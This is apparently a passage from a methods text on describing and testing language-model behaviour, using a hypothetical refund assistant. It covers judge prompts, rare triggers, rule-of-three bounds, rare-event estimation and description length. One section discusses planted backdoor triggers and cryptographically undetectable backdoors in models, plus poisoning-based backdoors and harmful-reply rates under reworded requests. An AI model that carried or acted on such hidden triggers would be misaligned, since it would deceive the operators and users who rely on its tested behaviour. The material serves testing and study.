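Many people already compare models by their manner. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) collects examples from YouTube and Reddit of people trying a model on a particular task and judging it by subjective criteria. Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024) automate this kind of comparison in *VibeCheck*. They define a "vibe" as an axis along which two texts can differ, such as formal to friendly, with a description of each end.

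In VibeCheck, GPT-4o reads a sample of prompts with two models' answers and proposes axes for comparing them. For each new pair of answers, two cheaper models judge which answer is higher on an axis, scoring 1 for the first model, −1 for the second and 0 for a tie. Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie. After testing the axes, VibeCheck looks for new ones in the pairs where the existing axes failed to show which model wrote which answer.

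A useful axis should meet three criteria. It should be well defined, meaning that the judges agree about it. Dunlap and colleagues measure this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Dunlap and colleagues discard axes with a kappa below 0.2, which is a lenient limit. If two verdicts are equally common, judges reach 0.2 by agreeing 60% of the time, compared with 50% if they guessed. An axis should also separate the models, so its average score must be at least 0.05 away from zero. If one model is friendlier in 30% of pairs and less friendly in 20%, the average is 0.10 and the axis passes. Finally, an axis should help predict which answer people prefer. They measure this but don't discard axes that fail, because they had already asked GPT-4o for useful ones.

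They then trained simple classifiers to predict, from the axis scores alone, which model wrote which answer and which answer was preferred.

| Task | Models | Author identified | Preference predicted | Share won by the preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena conversations | Llama 3 70B against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus | 80% | 61% | not given |
| News summaries | Command X against TNLG v2 | 71% | 61% | 71% |
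| Maths problems | GPT-4o against Llama 3 405B | 97% | 73% | 76% |
| Image captions | GPT-4V against Gemini 1.5 Flash | 99% | 89% | not given |

The axes identify the author well but predict preferences much less well. On summaries and maths problems, they were less accurate than always picking the more popular model, which would have been right about 71% and 76% of the time. The preferences in the last three rows came from language models, so only the 61% for Chatbot Arena concerns what people like. A ready-made list of ten axes, such as humour and formality, predicted those preferences equally well but identified the author only 72% of the time.

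VibeCheck tests whether scores on axes such as friendliness predict which model wrote each answer, using pairs that the classifier hasn't seen. The axes could have failed this test even if the language models judging friendliness agreed with each other, because their judgements don't determine which model wrote an answer. The test is therefore evidence that the axes do more than re-describe the answers.

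However, the test doesn't show that an axis has the right name. If the judges called any answer with exclamation marks friendly, the axis could still separate the models, but a reader who expected a "friendly" model to be kind to an upset customer would be misled. Pope and colleagues similarly found that sentences that missed a model's actual persona passed their statistical test. To check the name, a tester needs people to judge cases where friendliness and exclamation marks lead to different predictions, such as a kind reply without exclamation marks.

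Judges can disagree even about a property with a definite answer, so their disagreement about tone does not by itself show that tone depends on who judges it. Of the ten main axes in the Chatbot Arena comparison, the judges agreed least on the use of personal pronouns, with a kappa of 0.32, compared with 0.62 for humour. Yet anyone can count pronouns, and Llama used "I", "we" and "you" about three times as often as its rivals. A tester should use an ordinary program to measure such properties.

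Judges may still disagree when they have the same facts and definition. The author can then say in the claim who made the judgment. For example, anyone can check the claim "Eight in ten customers in our survey called the refusals evasive" by repeating the survey, even if nothing further settles whether the refusals were evasive.

### Rewording the judge's question

An LLM judge's verdict can also depend on how the tester words the question. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with five models as judges on 12 datasets. For each kind of judgment, the study used an established prompt and four rewordings of it, which Claude 3 Opus wrote and human reviewers checked for changes of meaning.

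When a judge received the same prompt repeatedly, with almost no randomness in its sampling, kappa was 0.89. For reworded prompts, the paper's headline kappa is 0.24, though its detailed results by question and model average 0.40. If a judge calls 80% of replies warm under each of two wordings, its verdicts would match 68% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.40 means that they match about 81% of the time.

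Ten human annotators who worked from the same reworded instructions were much more consistent, with a kappa of 0.80. The human figures may not be directly comparable with the others, because Subasic and colleagues converted them to a scale from 0 to 1. But earlier studies also found that rewording instructions lowered people's agreement by only about 0.1.

Agreement was lower for more subjective questions. Kappa averaged 0.69 for whether the evidence supported an answer and 0.47 for whether an answer was correct. It was 0.39 for whether a reply was interesting, and 0.26 for its overall quality.

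Some of the disagreement may be reasonable. One prompt asked whether a reply was "understandable", and a rewording asked whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend". A difficult but intelligible reply should pass the first test and fail the second. People who compared the prompts in pairs rated their equivalence at 76 out of 100 on average. Randomness can lower agreement as much as rewording does, since repeating an identical prompt at a temperature of 0.7 gave a kappa of 0.39.

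Rewording the prompt sometimes changed which model ranked first, but not in the way you would expect from the kappas. When judges ranked four models on factual correctness, a model's position changed in 43% of comparisons between prompts, but in one test of dialogue quality the ranking never changed. "Model A is warmer than model B" may therefore be a safer claim than "model A is warm in 70% of replies", though the evidence covers only four models and 100 examples per task.

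Testers can respond to these results by measuring the disagreement and reporting it. An author could write, "Between 58% and 74% of refusals give no clear reason, depending on which of five wordings the judge receives." Averaging the verdicts also helps. On three datasets with human ratings, the judges' verdicts had a correlation with them of between 0.42 and 0.49 with the usual prompt, and about 0.54 when averaged over five wordings. Counting only the cases where most wordings gave the same verdict raised the correlation to between 0.55 and 0.63, but this leaves out the hardest cases.

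Agreement among judges doesn't make them right, so the tester also needs some verdicts from people. With these, the tester can correct a rate for the judge's known errors:

corrected rate = (rate the judge reports − false alarm rate) / (hit rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose the judge marks as evasive 90% of the refusals that people call evasive and 20% of those that people call frank. If it marks 55% of all refusals as evasive, the corrected rate is (0.55 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 50%. This assumes the judge has the same error rates on new refusals as on the ones people checked.

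Clearer predicates can reduce disagreement between judges. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) borrows two remedies from law: rewriting ambiguous rules and telling judges how to interpret them. Both made a panel of language models more consistent on 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations. But Hart pointed out that rules of interpretation also need interpreting, and a rewrite can improve agreement by making the rule test for something else. Judges would rarely disagree about whether a refusal "contains a number", for example, but a refusal that gave the shop's phone number and no reason would pass.

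## Exceptions, context and rare triggers

An author who writes that the refund assistant approves claims of up to £50 "except in some cases" could mean any of three things:

- The assistant treats certain messages differently, and the author knows which ones. For example, it passes a message to a human if the customer mentions legal action.
- The assistant's decision depends on something outside the message. It might decline a £30 claim from a customer who has already had a refund in the same conversation. It might also approve more claims during a sale, because the shop has changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the assistant receives before every conversation.
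- The assistant has a trigger, a feature of the input that switches it to different behaviour, and nobody has found it. Perhaps it refunds any amount, even £5,000, if the message contains a certain string of digits.

An author can describe known exceptions and effects of context, but can only search for undiscovered triggers and report how thorough the search was.

Effects of context are easy to mistake for chance. The notation M(y|x) covers them as long as x includes the system prompt and the whole conversation. If x is only the latest message, the assistant looks random when one customer's £30 claim succeeds and another's identical claim fails. A tester who sends every message in a new conversation will miss the rule about second refunds, because it never applies. New conversations keep the runs independent, but a tester also needs to repeat the same messages after different earlier exchanges.

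### Writing an exception down

Prose descriptions usually introduce an exception with "unless". "It approves claims of up to £50 unless the customer mentions legal action" cancels the approval but doesn't specify what happens instead. The assistant could decline the claim or pass it to a human.

A branch in a program has to specify the outcome as well as the condition. For context, the program also needs state, meaning that it stores facts from earlier in the conversation. Here is a version of the refund program for an assistant that allows one refund per conversation:

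```python
class Conversation:
    def __init__(self):
        self.refunded = False

    def decide(self, message, amount):
        if judge(message, "mentions legal action"):
            return "pass to a human"
        if self.refunded or amount > 100:
            return "decline"
        if amount <= 50 or random.random() < 0.7:
            self.refunded = True
            return "approve"
        return "decline"
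```

State makes testing harder because one chance mismatch can cause another. Suppose the program approves a £65 claim that the real assistant happens to refuse. If the customer then makes a £30 claim, the program declines it and the assistant approves it. A tester can avoid this by setting `refunded` from the assistant's actual decisions before each prediction.

In a rule list, the order of the rules determines which ones are exceptions to others. The original list for the refund assistant begins with the rule about legal action, followed by approval up to £50, refusal above £100 and approval of everything else. Moving the legal rule changes the predictions:

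| Position of the legal rule | £30 claim with a threat | £80 claim with a threat | £140 claim with a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Human | Human | Human |
| Second | Approve | Human | Human |
| Third | Approve | Human | Decline |
| Last | Approve | Approve | Decline |

The four lists contain the same rules and agree on every message without a threat. If both threats in every 1,000 messages come with claims of up to £50, the correct order has a fidelity of 0.955 and each of the others has 0.953. A test on ordinary messages would barely distinguish the correct list from the three wrong ones, and it couldn't distinguish the wrong ones from each other.

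Default logic, which Raymond Reiter proposed in 1980, can express exceptions without an order. A default has a prerequisite, a condition that must be consistent with everything else the reader believes, and a conclusion:

claim is £50 or less : no legal threat / approve

A manager who knows only that a customer wants £30 back can use this default to predict approval, then withdraw the prediction if they learn that the customer mentioned a solicitor. With the strict rule "if the claim is £50 or less and there is no legal threat, approve it", the manager couldn't predict anything before checking for a threat.

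Defaults can conflict, as the sentences in the prose description did for a £30 claim that included a threat. A cautious reader then draws no conclusion, while a bolder one could accept either of the conflicting conclusions. The author can prevent this by ranking the defaults, which makes order matter again, or by stating the exception within the default, as above.

Ripple-down rules, which Compton and Jansen developed in the 1980s after maintaining a medical expert system, suit an author who discovers exceptions one at a time. When a rule gives a wrong answer, the author attaches an exception to that rule and stores the case that exposed the mistake:

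- If the claim is £50 or less, approve it.
  - Except that if the message mentions legal action, pass it to a human. (Stored case: "I want my £30 back or I'll take legal action.")
- If the claim is above £100, decline it.

The exception applies only where the rule above it would have applied, so it can't change any other prediction, and the stored cases serve as tests for later changes. But these rules wrongly predict a refusal when a customer threatens to sue over a £140 coat, a message the assistant would pass to a human. An author who puts the legal rule first gets this case right by assuming that what happened with one £30 threat holds for claims of every size. That assumption could be wrong for another assistant.

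The natural method with exemplars is to write a contrast pair. To show an effect of context, the two exemplars have the same final customer message but differ in what came before it. For example, the model might give a refund when a customer opens the conversation with "My £20 mug arrived cracked", but refuse if the customer sends the same message after an earlier refund.

A pair can mislead readers if its messages also differ in wording. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the models that would receive them. For one request, which asked how to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful reply from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. Most rewordings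 will matter less, but an author should still try several wordings of each message before attributing a difference to the feature that the pair is meant to show.

### How many messages it takes to meet a trigger

The chance of missing a trigger follows the formula given earlier for a faulty program that passes random tests. If the trigger appears in a share p of messages, n random messages all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For legal threats, which appear in 1 message in 500, the chance that 500 random messages include none is 0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 37%. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, (1 − p)ⁿ has to fall to 0.05, which gives

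n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small.

| Share of messages with the trigger | Chance that 500 messages all miss it | Messages needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.7% | 300 |
| 1 in 500 | 37% | 1,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.95% | 3 million |

These figures assume that the trigger always works and that the tester always notices. If the trigger works only half the time, the tester needs about twice as many messages. A trigger that requires two unrelated features, each present in 1 message in 100, appears in only 1 message in 10,000.

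A tester who suspects a particular trigger, such as a legal threat, can write 100 examples in an afternoon, whereas collecting 100 from the logs would require about 50,000 messages. Without a suspected trigger, there is no obvious way to search, because messages, unlike the numbers in FIND, have no natural order to work through.

Once a tester has found one message that sets off a rare trigger, identifying the cause takes much less work. Suppose a single word in a 64-word message is responsible. The tester can identify it with six queries by removing half of the remaining candidates each time.

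A model can also give a rare, odd reply to an ordinary message that contains no trigger. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B. When the model always chose its most probable token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful reply. Resending the message usually distinguishes the two cases, because a reliable trigger will produce the odd reply again, while a one-in-10,000 reply almost certainly won't recur.

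### What zero sightings allow an author to claim

Suppose the tester sends n random messages and never sees the behaviour. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the behaviour's true share were higher than this, the tester would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing nothing. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The two-sided interval used earlier for approval rates would give about 3.7/n. If the behaviour doesn't appear in 500 messages, its share could still be as high as 0.6%, or up to 60 messages a day for a shop that receives 10,000.

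With 3,000 messages, an author could write: "In 3,000 messages drawn at random from the March logs, the assistant never refunded more than £100. At 95% confidence, it refunds more than that for fewer than 1 in 1,000 such messages." The sample doesn't justify writing that the assistant never makes such a refund. The bound also covers only messages like those in the March logs, so it doesn't apply to messages from people trying to trick the assistant into a refund. If an LLM judge checks the replies and catches only 80% of the large refunds, the bound rises to 3/(0.8 × 3,000), or 1 in 800.

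### Estimating behaviour too rare to sample

A tester can sometimes measure a rare behaviour by oversampling the inputs that cause it and correcting for this afterwards. For example, suppose that 100 of 200 test messages contain legal threats, and the assistant passes those 100 to a human and none of the others. Threats are 250 times as common in the test set as in the logs, so each one counts for 1/250 of a message. The estimated share of messages that go to a human is (100 × 1/250) / 200 = 0.002, which matches the share of threats in the logs.

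This is importance sampling, and it requires the tester to know which inputs to oversample and how common they normally are. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested ways to automate the search. It used small language models with one, two or four layers, and estimated how often random text of a given kind would make a particular token the model's most likely next token. The true probabilities, measured from about 4.3 billion samples, were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could call the model only about 65,000 times, so random sampling would almost never have produced the event.

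Two of the methods used importance sampling, with gradients (measures of how the output responds to small changes in the input) to find promising inputs. The other two fitted a distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolated it. The better of these two extrapolation methods split each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part, turning n samples into n² artificial ones. Importance sampling was the most accurate approach, but extrapolation also did better than random sampling.

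That ranking depends on how the researchers scored the estimates. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a real tester wouldn't have. Without the adjustment, the searches for inputs often found nothing and estimated zero for the rarest events, while the method that recombined activations tended to overestimate.

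Parulekar and Liu's own method works in stages, much as one could reach a one-in-a-million event through six successive one-in-ten events. It was the most accurate method on two of the three models, and tied on the third, when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. The older method's tendency to overestimate became an advantage when underestimates counted for much more, so someone checking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer the older method.

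All of these methods need gradients or activations, so an observer with black-box access can't use them. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) uses no samples, but covers only networks with random, untrained weights.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, take an approach that an outside observer could partly copy. They measure each test query's elicitation probability p, the probability that a reply to it shows the behaviour, and extrapolate from the ten highest values. The method converts each p to a score ψ = −log(−log p) and assumes that, among the highest scores,

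log(share of queries with a score above ψ) = aψ + b

For example, suppose that 1 query in 100 has an elicitation probability p of at least 0.1%, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 1%. Then −log p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6, when the number of queries rises tenfold. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold rise, the worst query in 10,000 should have an elicitation probability of about 5%, and the worst in 100,000 about 13%.

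Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions for making dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all test sizes. Most of these experiments used the model's own probabilities for a fixed sentence or keyword, which an outside observer may not be able to see. In a smaller experiment, the researchers estimated the probabilities from at least 100 replies per query. They correctly predicted whether the worst query would produce the behaviour in more than half of its replies 75% of the time. An observer who sees only the replies could do this, but 1,000 queries would require at least 100,000 replies.

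The forecasts also assume the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries the model will receive later. Even when they do, a small test set may contain no queries of a rare kind. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, built a test in which 0.32% of prompts were especially effective attacks. A sample of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a later set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. The highest scores in the sample then come from ordinary prompts and can't be used to forecast the attacks. On real prompts labelled toxic in a dataset, the method underestimated the worst case for all eleven models they tried. Their remedy is to retrain the model so that its failures are easier to forecast, which an outside observer can't do.

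Two other methods reduce the number of replies needed. Angell and colleagues sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correct for the difference, which lets them estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 replies. Making the unsafe version requires the model's weights. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), Dorman, Gillman and colleagues instead keep the first part of a reply, have the model rewrite the rest, and favour rewrites that come closer to the rare behaviour. The simplest form of their method could work without the weights if the interface lets a tester continue a partial reply. So far, they have used it to find out how often a small model that writes children's stories produces text that is hard to read.

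### Triggers that nobody can feasibly find

For some triggers, no practical number of queries is enough. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could plant a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key change an application slightly so that the classifier approves it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original differ. The method relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of the key can produce, so finding a trigger would amount to forging a signature.

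The proof assumes that the trainer is malicious, that the searcher has limited computing power, and that one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, though much of cryptography depends on them. The result is about what a trainer could do and isn't evidence that any company has done it.

Despite this result, a rule-of-three bound based on random applications is still correct for ordinary applicants, whose applications practically never contain a valid signature. But someone with the key can put a trigger in every application. Black-box tests can therefore support the claim that a behaviour is rare among ordinary inputs, but not that a model has no hidden triggers.

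*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that attackers can't get this level of protection if the trigger enters the model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. The attacker's training procedure learns the trigger from examples, so a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used could repeat the procedure and reconstruct the trigger. Consistent with this, in experiments on four language models, the attacker couldn't install triggers that were too hard for the defender to learn. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, and collecting them can be the hardest part.

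### Marking the untested region

Because a search can always miss something, a description should include where its author looked. For the refund assistant, the author could write:

> We tested this description on 3,000 opening messages in English, drawn at random from the March logs, with claims of up to £300. We did not test other languages, later messages in a conversation, or larger claims. Within the tested range, unlisted exceptions affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 messages, at 95% confidence.

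If the author leaves this out, the effect depends on the description language. A prose description that doesn't mention Polish gives no explicit prediction for a £30 claim in Polish, although many readers will assume that the usual rule applies. The refund program and a rule list that ends in "otherwise, approve it" both give "approve", just as they would for a kind of message the author had tested.

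The program's answer is worse than no answer for a manager who relies on the description, because nothing marks it as a guess. But it is more useful than no answer to a tester, who can check it. The tester can run the program on 300 Polish messages, compare the results with the assistant's decisions and discover that the guess was wrong.

The program can serve both readers if the author adds a third kind of answer:

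```python
def predict(message, amount, is_first):
    in_english = judge(message, "is in English")
    if not (in_english and is_first and amount <= 300):
        return "not tested"
    return decide(message, amount)
```

Goldwasser and colleagues mention a similar idea in machine learning, where a classifier may answer "Don't Know". The check won't catch a trigger inside the tested range, so the description still needs the bound of 1 in 1,000.

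An author could also misuse the third answer to avoid difficult cases. As with anchors, a tester should therefore report both the share of messages that get a prediction and the fidelity on those messages. A program that returned "not tested" for every middle-band claim and every legal threat would have a fidelity of 1 on 84.8% of messages, but it would make no prediction for a customer with a broken £80 lamp.

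## How long a description should be

Adding an exception can make a description more faithful, but it also makes it longer and slower to read. Jorma Rissanen's minimum description length principle (1978) offers a way to decide whether an exception is worth its length. It measures both the description and its mistakes in bits, so the author can check whether the exception lowers their total.

### The cost of a rule and its errors

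Suppose that the shop's head office has a list of 1,000 customer messages and wants to know what the refund assistant decided in each case. The shop could send a description of the assistant, followed by the corrections that head office needs to recover every decision exactly. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* defines the total cost as

total = L(description) + L(decisions, given the description)

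where L is a length in bits. The best description is the one with the lowest total. With no description at all, the shop could send one bit per decision, 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, at a cost of 1,000 bits.

The totals below for four descriptions exclude legal threats for now. The rule lengths are assumptions, but the length of the corrections follows from the number of errors.

| Description | Bits for the rule | Bits for corrections | Total |
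|---|---|---|---|
| Approve up to £50, decline the rest | 40 | 485 | 525 |
| Approve up to £100, decline the rest | 40 | 265 | 305 |
| The same, with its 45 errors listed one by one | 40 | 450 | 490 |
| Approve up to £50, approve 70% from there to £100, decline the rest | 60 | 132 | 192 |

The £50 rule declines all 150 middle-band claims, but the assistant approved 105 of them. Head office therefore needs to know which 105 of the 1,000 predictions to reverse. If a share p of the predictions are wrong, the most efficient code needs an average of H(p) bits per decision, where H is the entropy used earlier for the spread of answers, here with two outcomes, right and wrong. For p = 0.105, H is 0.485 bits, or 485 bits for 1,000 decisions. The £100 rule is wrong only about the 45 refusals in the middle band, so p is 0.045 and the corrections take 265 bits. (Head office also needs to know p, which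 would add up to 10 bits to each of these totals.)

Listing the 45 errors is a more obvious way to correct the £100 rule, but it takes more bits. Identifying one message in 1,000 takes about 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so the list takes about 450 bits. Many of those bits are wasted on recording the order of the errors, which head office doesn't need.

A description that included the list would match all 1,000 decisions but fail on new cases. The list doesn't predict which of next month's middle-band claims the assistant will refuse. It also implies that the assistant would refuse any of the 45 refused messages if a customer resent it, when the assistant will approve it 70% of the time. Language models can make a similar mistake when they write descriptions. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), a model summarising large groups of similar principles sometimes produced overly long principles that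 listed details from the individual items.

The 70% rule doesn't predict individual refusals either, but it shows head office that only the 150 middle-band claims are uncertain. Each of those decisions takes an average of H(0.7) = 0.881 bits, or 132 bits in total. The rule is 20 bits longer than the £100 rule and saves 133 bits of corrections.

A longer rule is worthwhile only if there is enough data. The 70% rule saves about 0.13 bits per message, so it takes about 150 messages to make up for its extra 20 bits. With only 100 messages, the totals would be about 66 bits for the £100 rule and 73 for the 70% rule, so the principle would favour the simpler one. It therefore discourages authors from reading patterns into small samples. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) states the same condition for statistical models, where parameters that take more bits to describe must save correspondingly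 more bits on the data.

The assumed rule lengths also affect the result. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* explains that the choice of code takes the place of a prior probability. A rule of L bits has a prior weight of 2^(−L), so the 70% rule starts with about a millionth of the weight of the £100 rule. Here the data easily outweigh that difference, but in a closer case a different code could change which rule is chosen.

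### When the rare case matters most

We can now include the two messages in every 1,000 that mention legal action. There are 499,500 ways to choose two messages from 1,000, so telling head office which two went to a human takes log₂ 499,500 ≈ 19 bits. Suppose the clause "if the message mentions legal action, pass it to a human" takes 20 bits. Adding it to the 70% rule makes the rule 20 bits longer but saves the 19 bits, so the total hardly changes.

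With 10,000 messages, the clause would save about 205 bits and easily justify its length. But under the principle, a clause about any other 2 messages in 1,000 would be worth just as much, even if nobody cared how the assistant handled them. The shop may care more about the legal threats than about all the middle-band claims together, because a mishandled threat could end in court.

The author can allow for this by weighting fidelity by consequence. If a(x) is the agreement between the description and the assistant on message x, and w(x) is how much an error on that message matters, then

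weighted fidelity = Σ w(x) a(x) / Σ w(x)

where the sums run over the test messages. The table below gives each legal threat a weight of 100 and every other message a weight of 1. It assumes 598 small claims, 150 middle-band claims, 250 large claims and 2 legal threats.

| Description | Bits | Fidelity | Weighted fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 10 | 0.703 | 0.587 |
| Approve up to £100 | 40 | 0.953 | 0.795 |
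| Approve up to £100, but pass legal threats to a human | 60 | 0.955 | 0.962 |
| Approve 70% in the middle band | 60 | 0.998 | 0.833 |
| Approve 70% in the middle band and pass legal threats to a human | 80 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

An author with 60 bits has to choose between the 70% rate and the legal clause. The rate gives higher ordinary fidelity, but the clause gives higher weighted fidelity whenever a legal threat counts for more than 22.5 ordinary messages. The shop therefore doesn't need to settle on an exact weight.

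Weighting has the same effect as changing the query distribution. With these weights, legal threats make up a sixth of the total instead of 2 in 1,000. The author should publish the weights, because a different choice could make almost any of these descriptions look good or bad. A shop's lawyer and someone who only wants to forecast the cost of refunds would reasonably choose different weights.

Weighted fidelity is also hard to estimate from a random sample, because the 70% rule without the legal clause would get a perfect score on any sample with no legal threats. Oversampling legal threats, as with other rare inputs, avoids this.

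The most cautious approach is to judge a description by its worst error. In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) distinguishes expected error, the average over a distribution of inputs, from worst-case error, the largest disagreement on any input. Rao recommends worst-case error where safety is critical, but a tester with black-box access can't measure it.

### The best fidelity at each length

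The trade-off forms a curve. For each length k, take the most faithful description that is no longer than k:

F*(k) = highest fidelity of any description of at most k bits

Rao defines the same curve in terms of error and proves that the lowest possible error never rises as the length limit k increases, since a higher limit still allows every shorter description. For the refund assistant, the curve climbs steeply and then flattens. The £100 rule reaches 0.953 with 40 bits, the next 20 bits add 0.045, and the last 20 add 0.002. On the weighted curve, the same two 20-bit steps add 0.167 and 0.038.

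Where to stop on the curve depends on how much weight is given to length. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) expresses the choice as minimising a penalty for infidelity plus λ times a penalty for size, where λ is that weight. Minimum description length weights a bit of description and a bit of correction equally. That makes sense for sending data to head office, but a manager who has to remember the rules might accept more errors to avoid another clause. If only a complex description is faithful enough, *Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends adding a readable summary.

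It also helps to decide what the description is for before shortening it. *GACC-Bench* (2026) tested language models on a related task, compressing text and then answering questions from the compressed version. When the models could keep 20% of the text, accuracy was 61% if they knew the goal in advance and 43% if they didn't. The versions written without a goal were also longer on average.

### Why the curve depends on the language

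The same behaviour can have a short description in one language and a very long one in another. Suppose a model approves a loan if the applicant passes most of 31 tests. Describing this takes one sentence in prose and about one line in Python. Each branching point in a decision tree checks only one test, so the tree has to spell out the combinations. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) proves that a tree for a majority of d tests, where d is odd, needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) endpoints, which is 32,768 for 31 tests.

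Symbolic notation can be more compact than prose. *Context Compression Is Not One Thing* (2026) compared ways of condensing documents for language models to read. At the same length, ordinary prose kept about half as many named people, places and things as a symbolic notation that left out articles and connecting words. A prose summary 59% longer than the notation still kept only 78% as many.

Words that the reader already understands shorten a description the most. "It hides sarcastic comments" takes four words, but a program that recognises sarcasm without a language model would be very long, and probably not very good. The four words are enough because the reader already knows what sarcasm is. The natural-language predicates that Zhong and colleagues use rely on a language model's knowledge in the same way. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) similarly divides an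 explanation's length into an objective part for its structure and a subjective part for interpreting its components.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. This length depends on the programming language, but according to the invariance theorem, which Rao uses to justify the measure, switching from one general-purpose language to another changes it by no more than a constant. The constant is roughly the length of an interpreter, because a program in one language will run in the other if it comes with an interpreter.

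Rao points out that the constant becomes negligible for sufficiently complex functions, but descriptions that people can read are short. An interpreter could easily take thousands of bits, while the refund rules take 40 to 80, so we can't use the theorem to tell which of them is simplest. Someone could even design a language in which a single bit stands for the whole refund policy. When a person reads the description, their knowledge of English and of the world acts as the interpreter, and it is far larger than the description.

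No general procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data, because it would have to rule out every shorter program, including programs that run forever. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) explains that minimum description length avoids this problem by using a less powerful language. For example, an author who allows only decision lists with up to four conditions can search for the shortest one that fits.

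Kolmogorov complexity is still useful for proving that some descriptions have to be long. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, show that, apart from small terms,

bits to encode the right answer using the model's probabilities + length of a completely faithful explanation ≥ length of the shortest program that produces the right answer from the question

where each term is an average over questions. The reason is that the first two items together are one way to reconstruct the right answer, so they can't be much shorter than the shortest way. A good model makes the first term small. If the right answers depend on a great deal of knowledge, the right-hand side is large, so the explanation has to be long.

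Suzuki and Wang conclude that explanations should cover only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. Their theorem applies only to explanations that reproduce the model's probabilities to any precision, so it does not show how long a description with 95% fidelity has to be. It also places no useful limit on the length of a description of the refund decisions alone, because naming one of three decisions takes less than two bits.

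### Measured curves

Researchers can't be sure they have found the best description of a given length, so a measured curve shows only what one method achieved. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) compared two methods of extracting rules from classifiers that label the points in a network. On one dataset, the new method reached a fidelity of 90.7% with 77 rules, while the older one reached 78.6% with 318. On another, the figures were 99.9% with 31 rules and 69.7% with 153. A long description may therefore result from a poor search rather than from complicated behaviour.

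The choice of test cases matters too. White (2026), in *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons*, uses a weighted sum of features for each label to describe classifiers that can give one item several labels. The fidelity of these descriptions rose steadily as they used more features. But White measured fidelity on the cases used to fit the descriptions, where extra features can help by fitting chance patterns in the sample. The decision trees in the comparison were tested on new cases, so the curves aren't directly comparable.

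For prose, the best evidence comes from descriptions of people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) has a language model write principles that would explain the choices, such as "Select the response that provides a concrete code example." It describes a short list of principles as a lossy compression of the decisions behind the data. Clifford and colleagues used three datasets and six language models to measure how well such lists predict choices the method hasn't seen. They also developed a version of the method that filters out weak principles and rewrites others.

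The improved version gained little accuracy beyond 20 to 30 principles under a simple majority vote. On Chatbot Arena data, accuracy fell after that point because weaker principles began to outvote better ones. In theory, allowing a longer description can't lower accuracy, since the author can leave out the extra principles, but measured accuracy can fall if the reader gives every principle a vote.

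Even at the chosen length of 30 principles, a language model that read the improved lists predicted only 65.5% of the choices, compared with 50% for guessing. A list's length was also a poor guide to its content. On one dataset, lists written by two models were almost equally accurate (65.7% and 66.0%), but one emphasised relationships and feelings and the other practical advice.

Clifford and colleagues point out that a language model can use its own preferences to resolve conflicts between principles, so some of the accuracy comes from the model reading the list, not the list itself. With the original method's principles, a language model and a majority vote made the same prediction in only 73% of cases. Rewriting the principles raised agreement to 78%.

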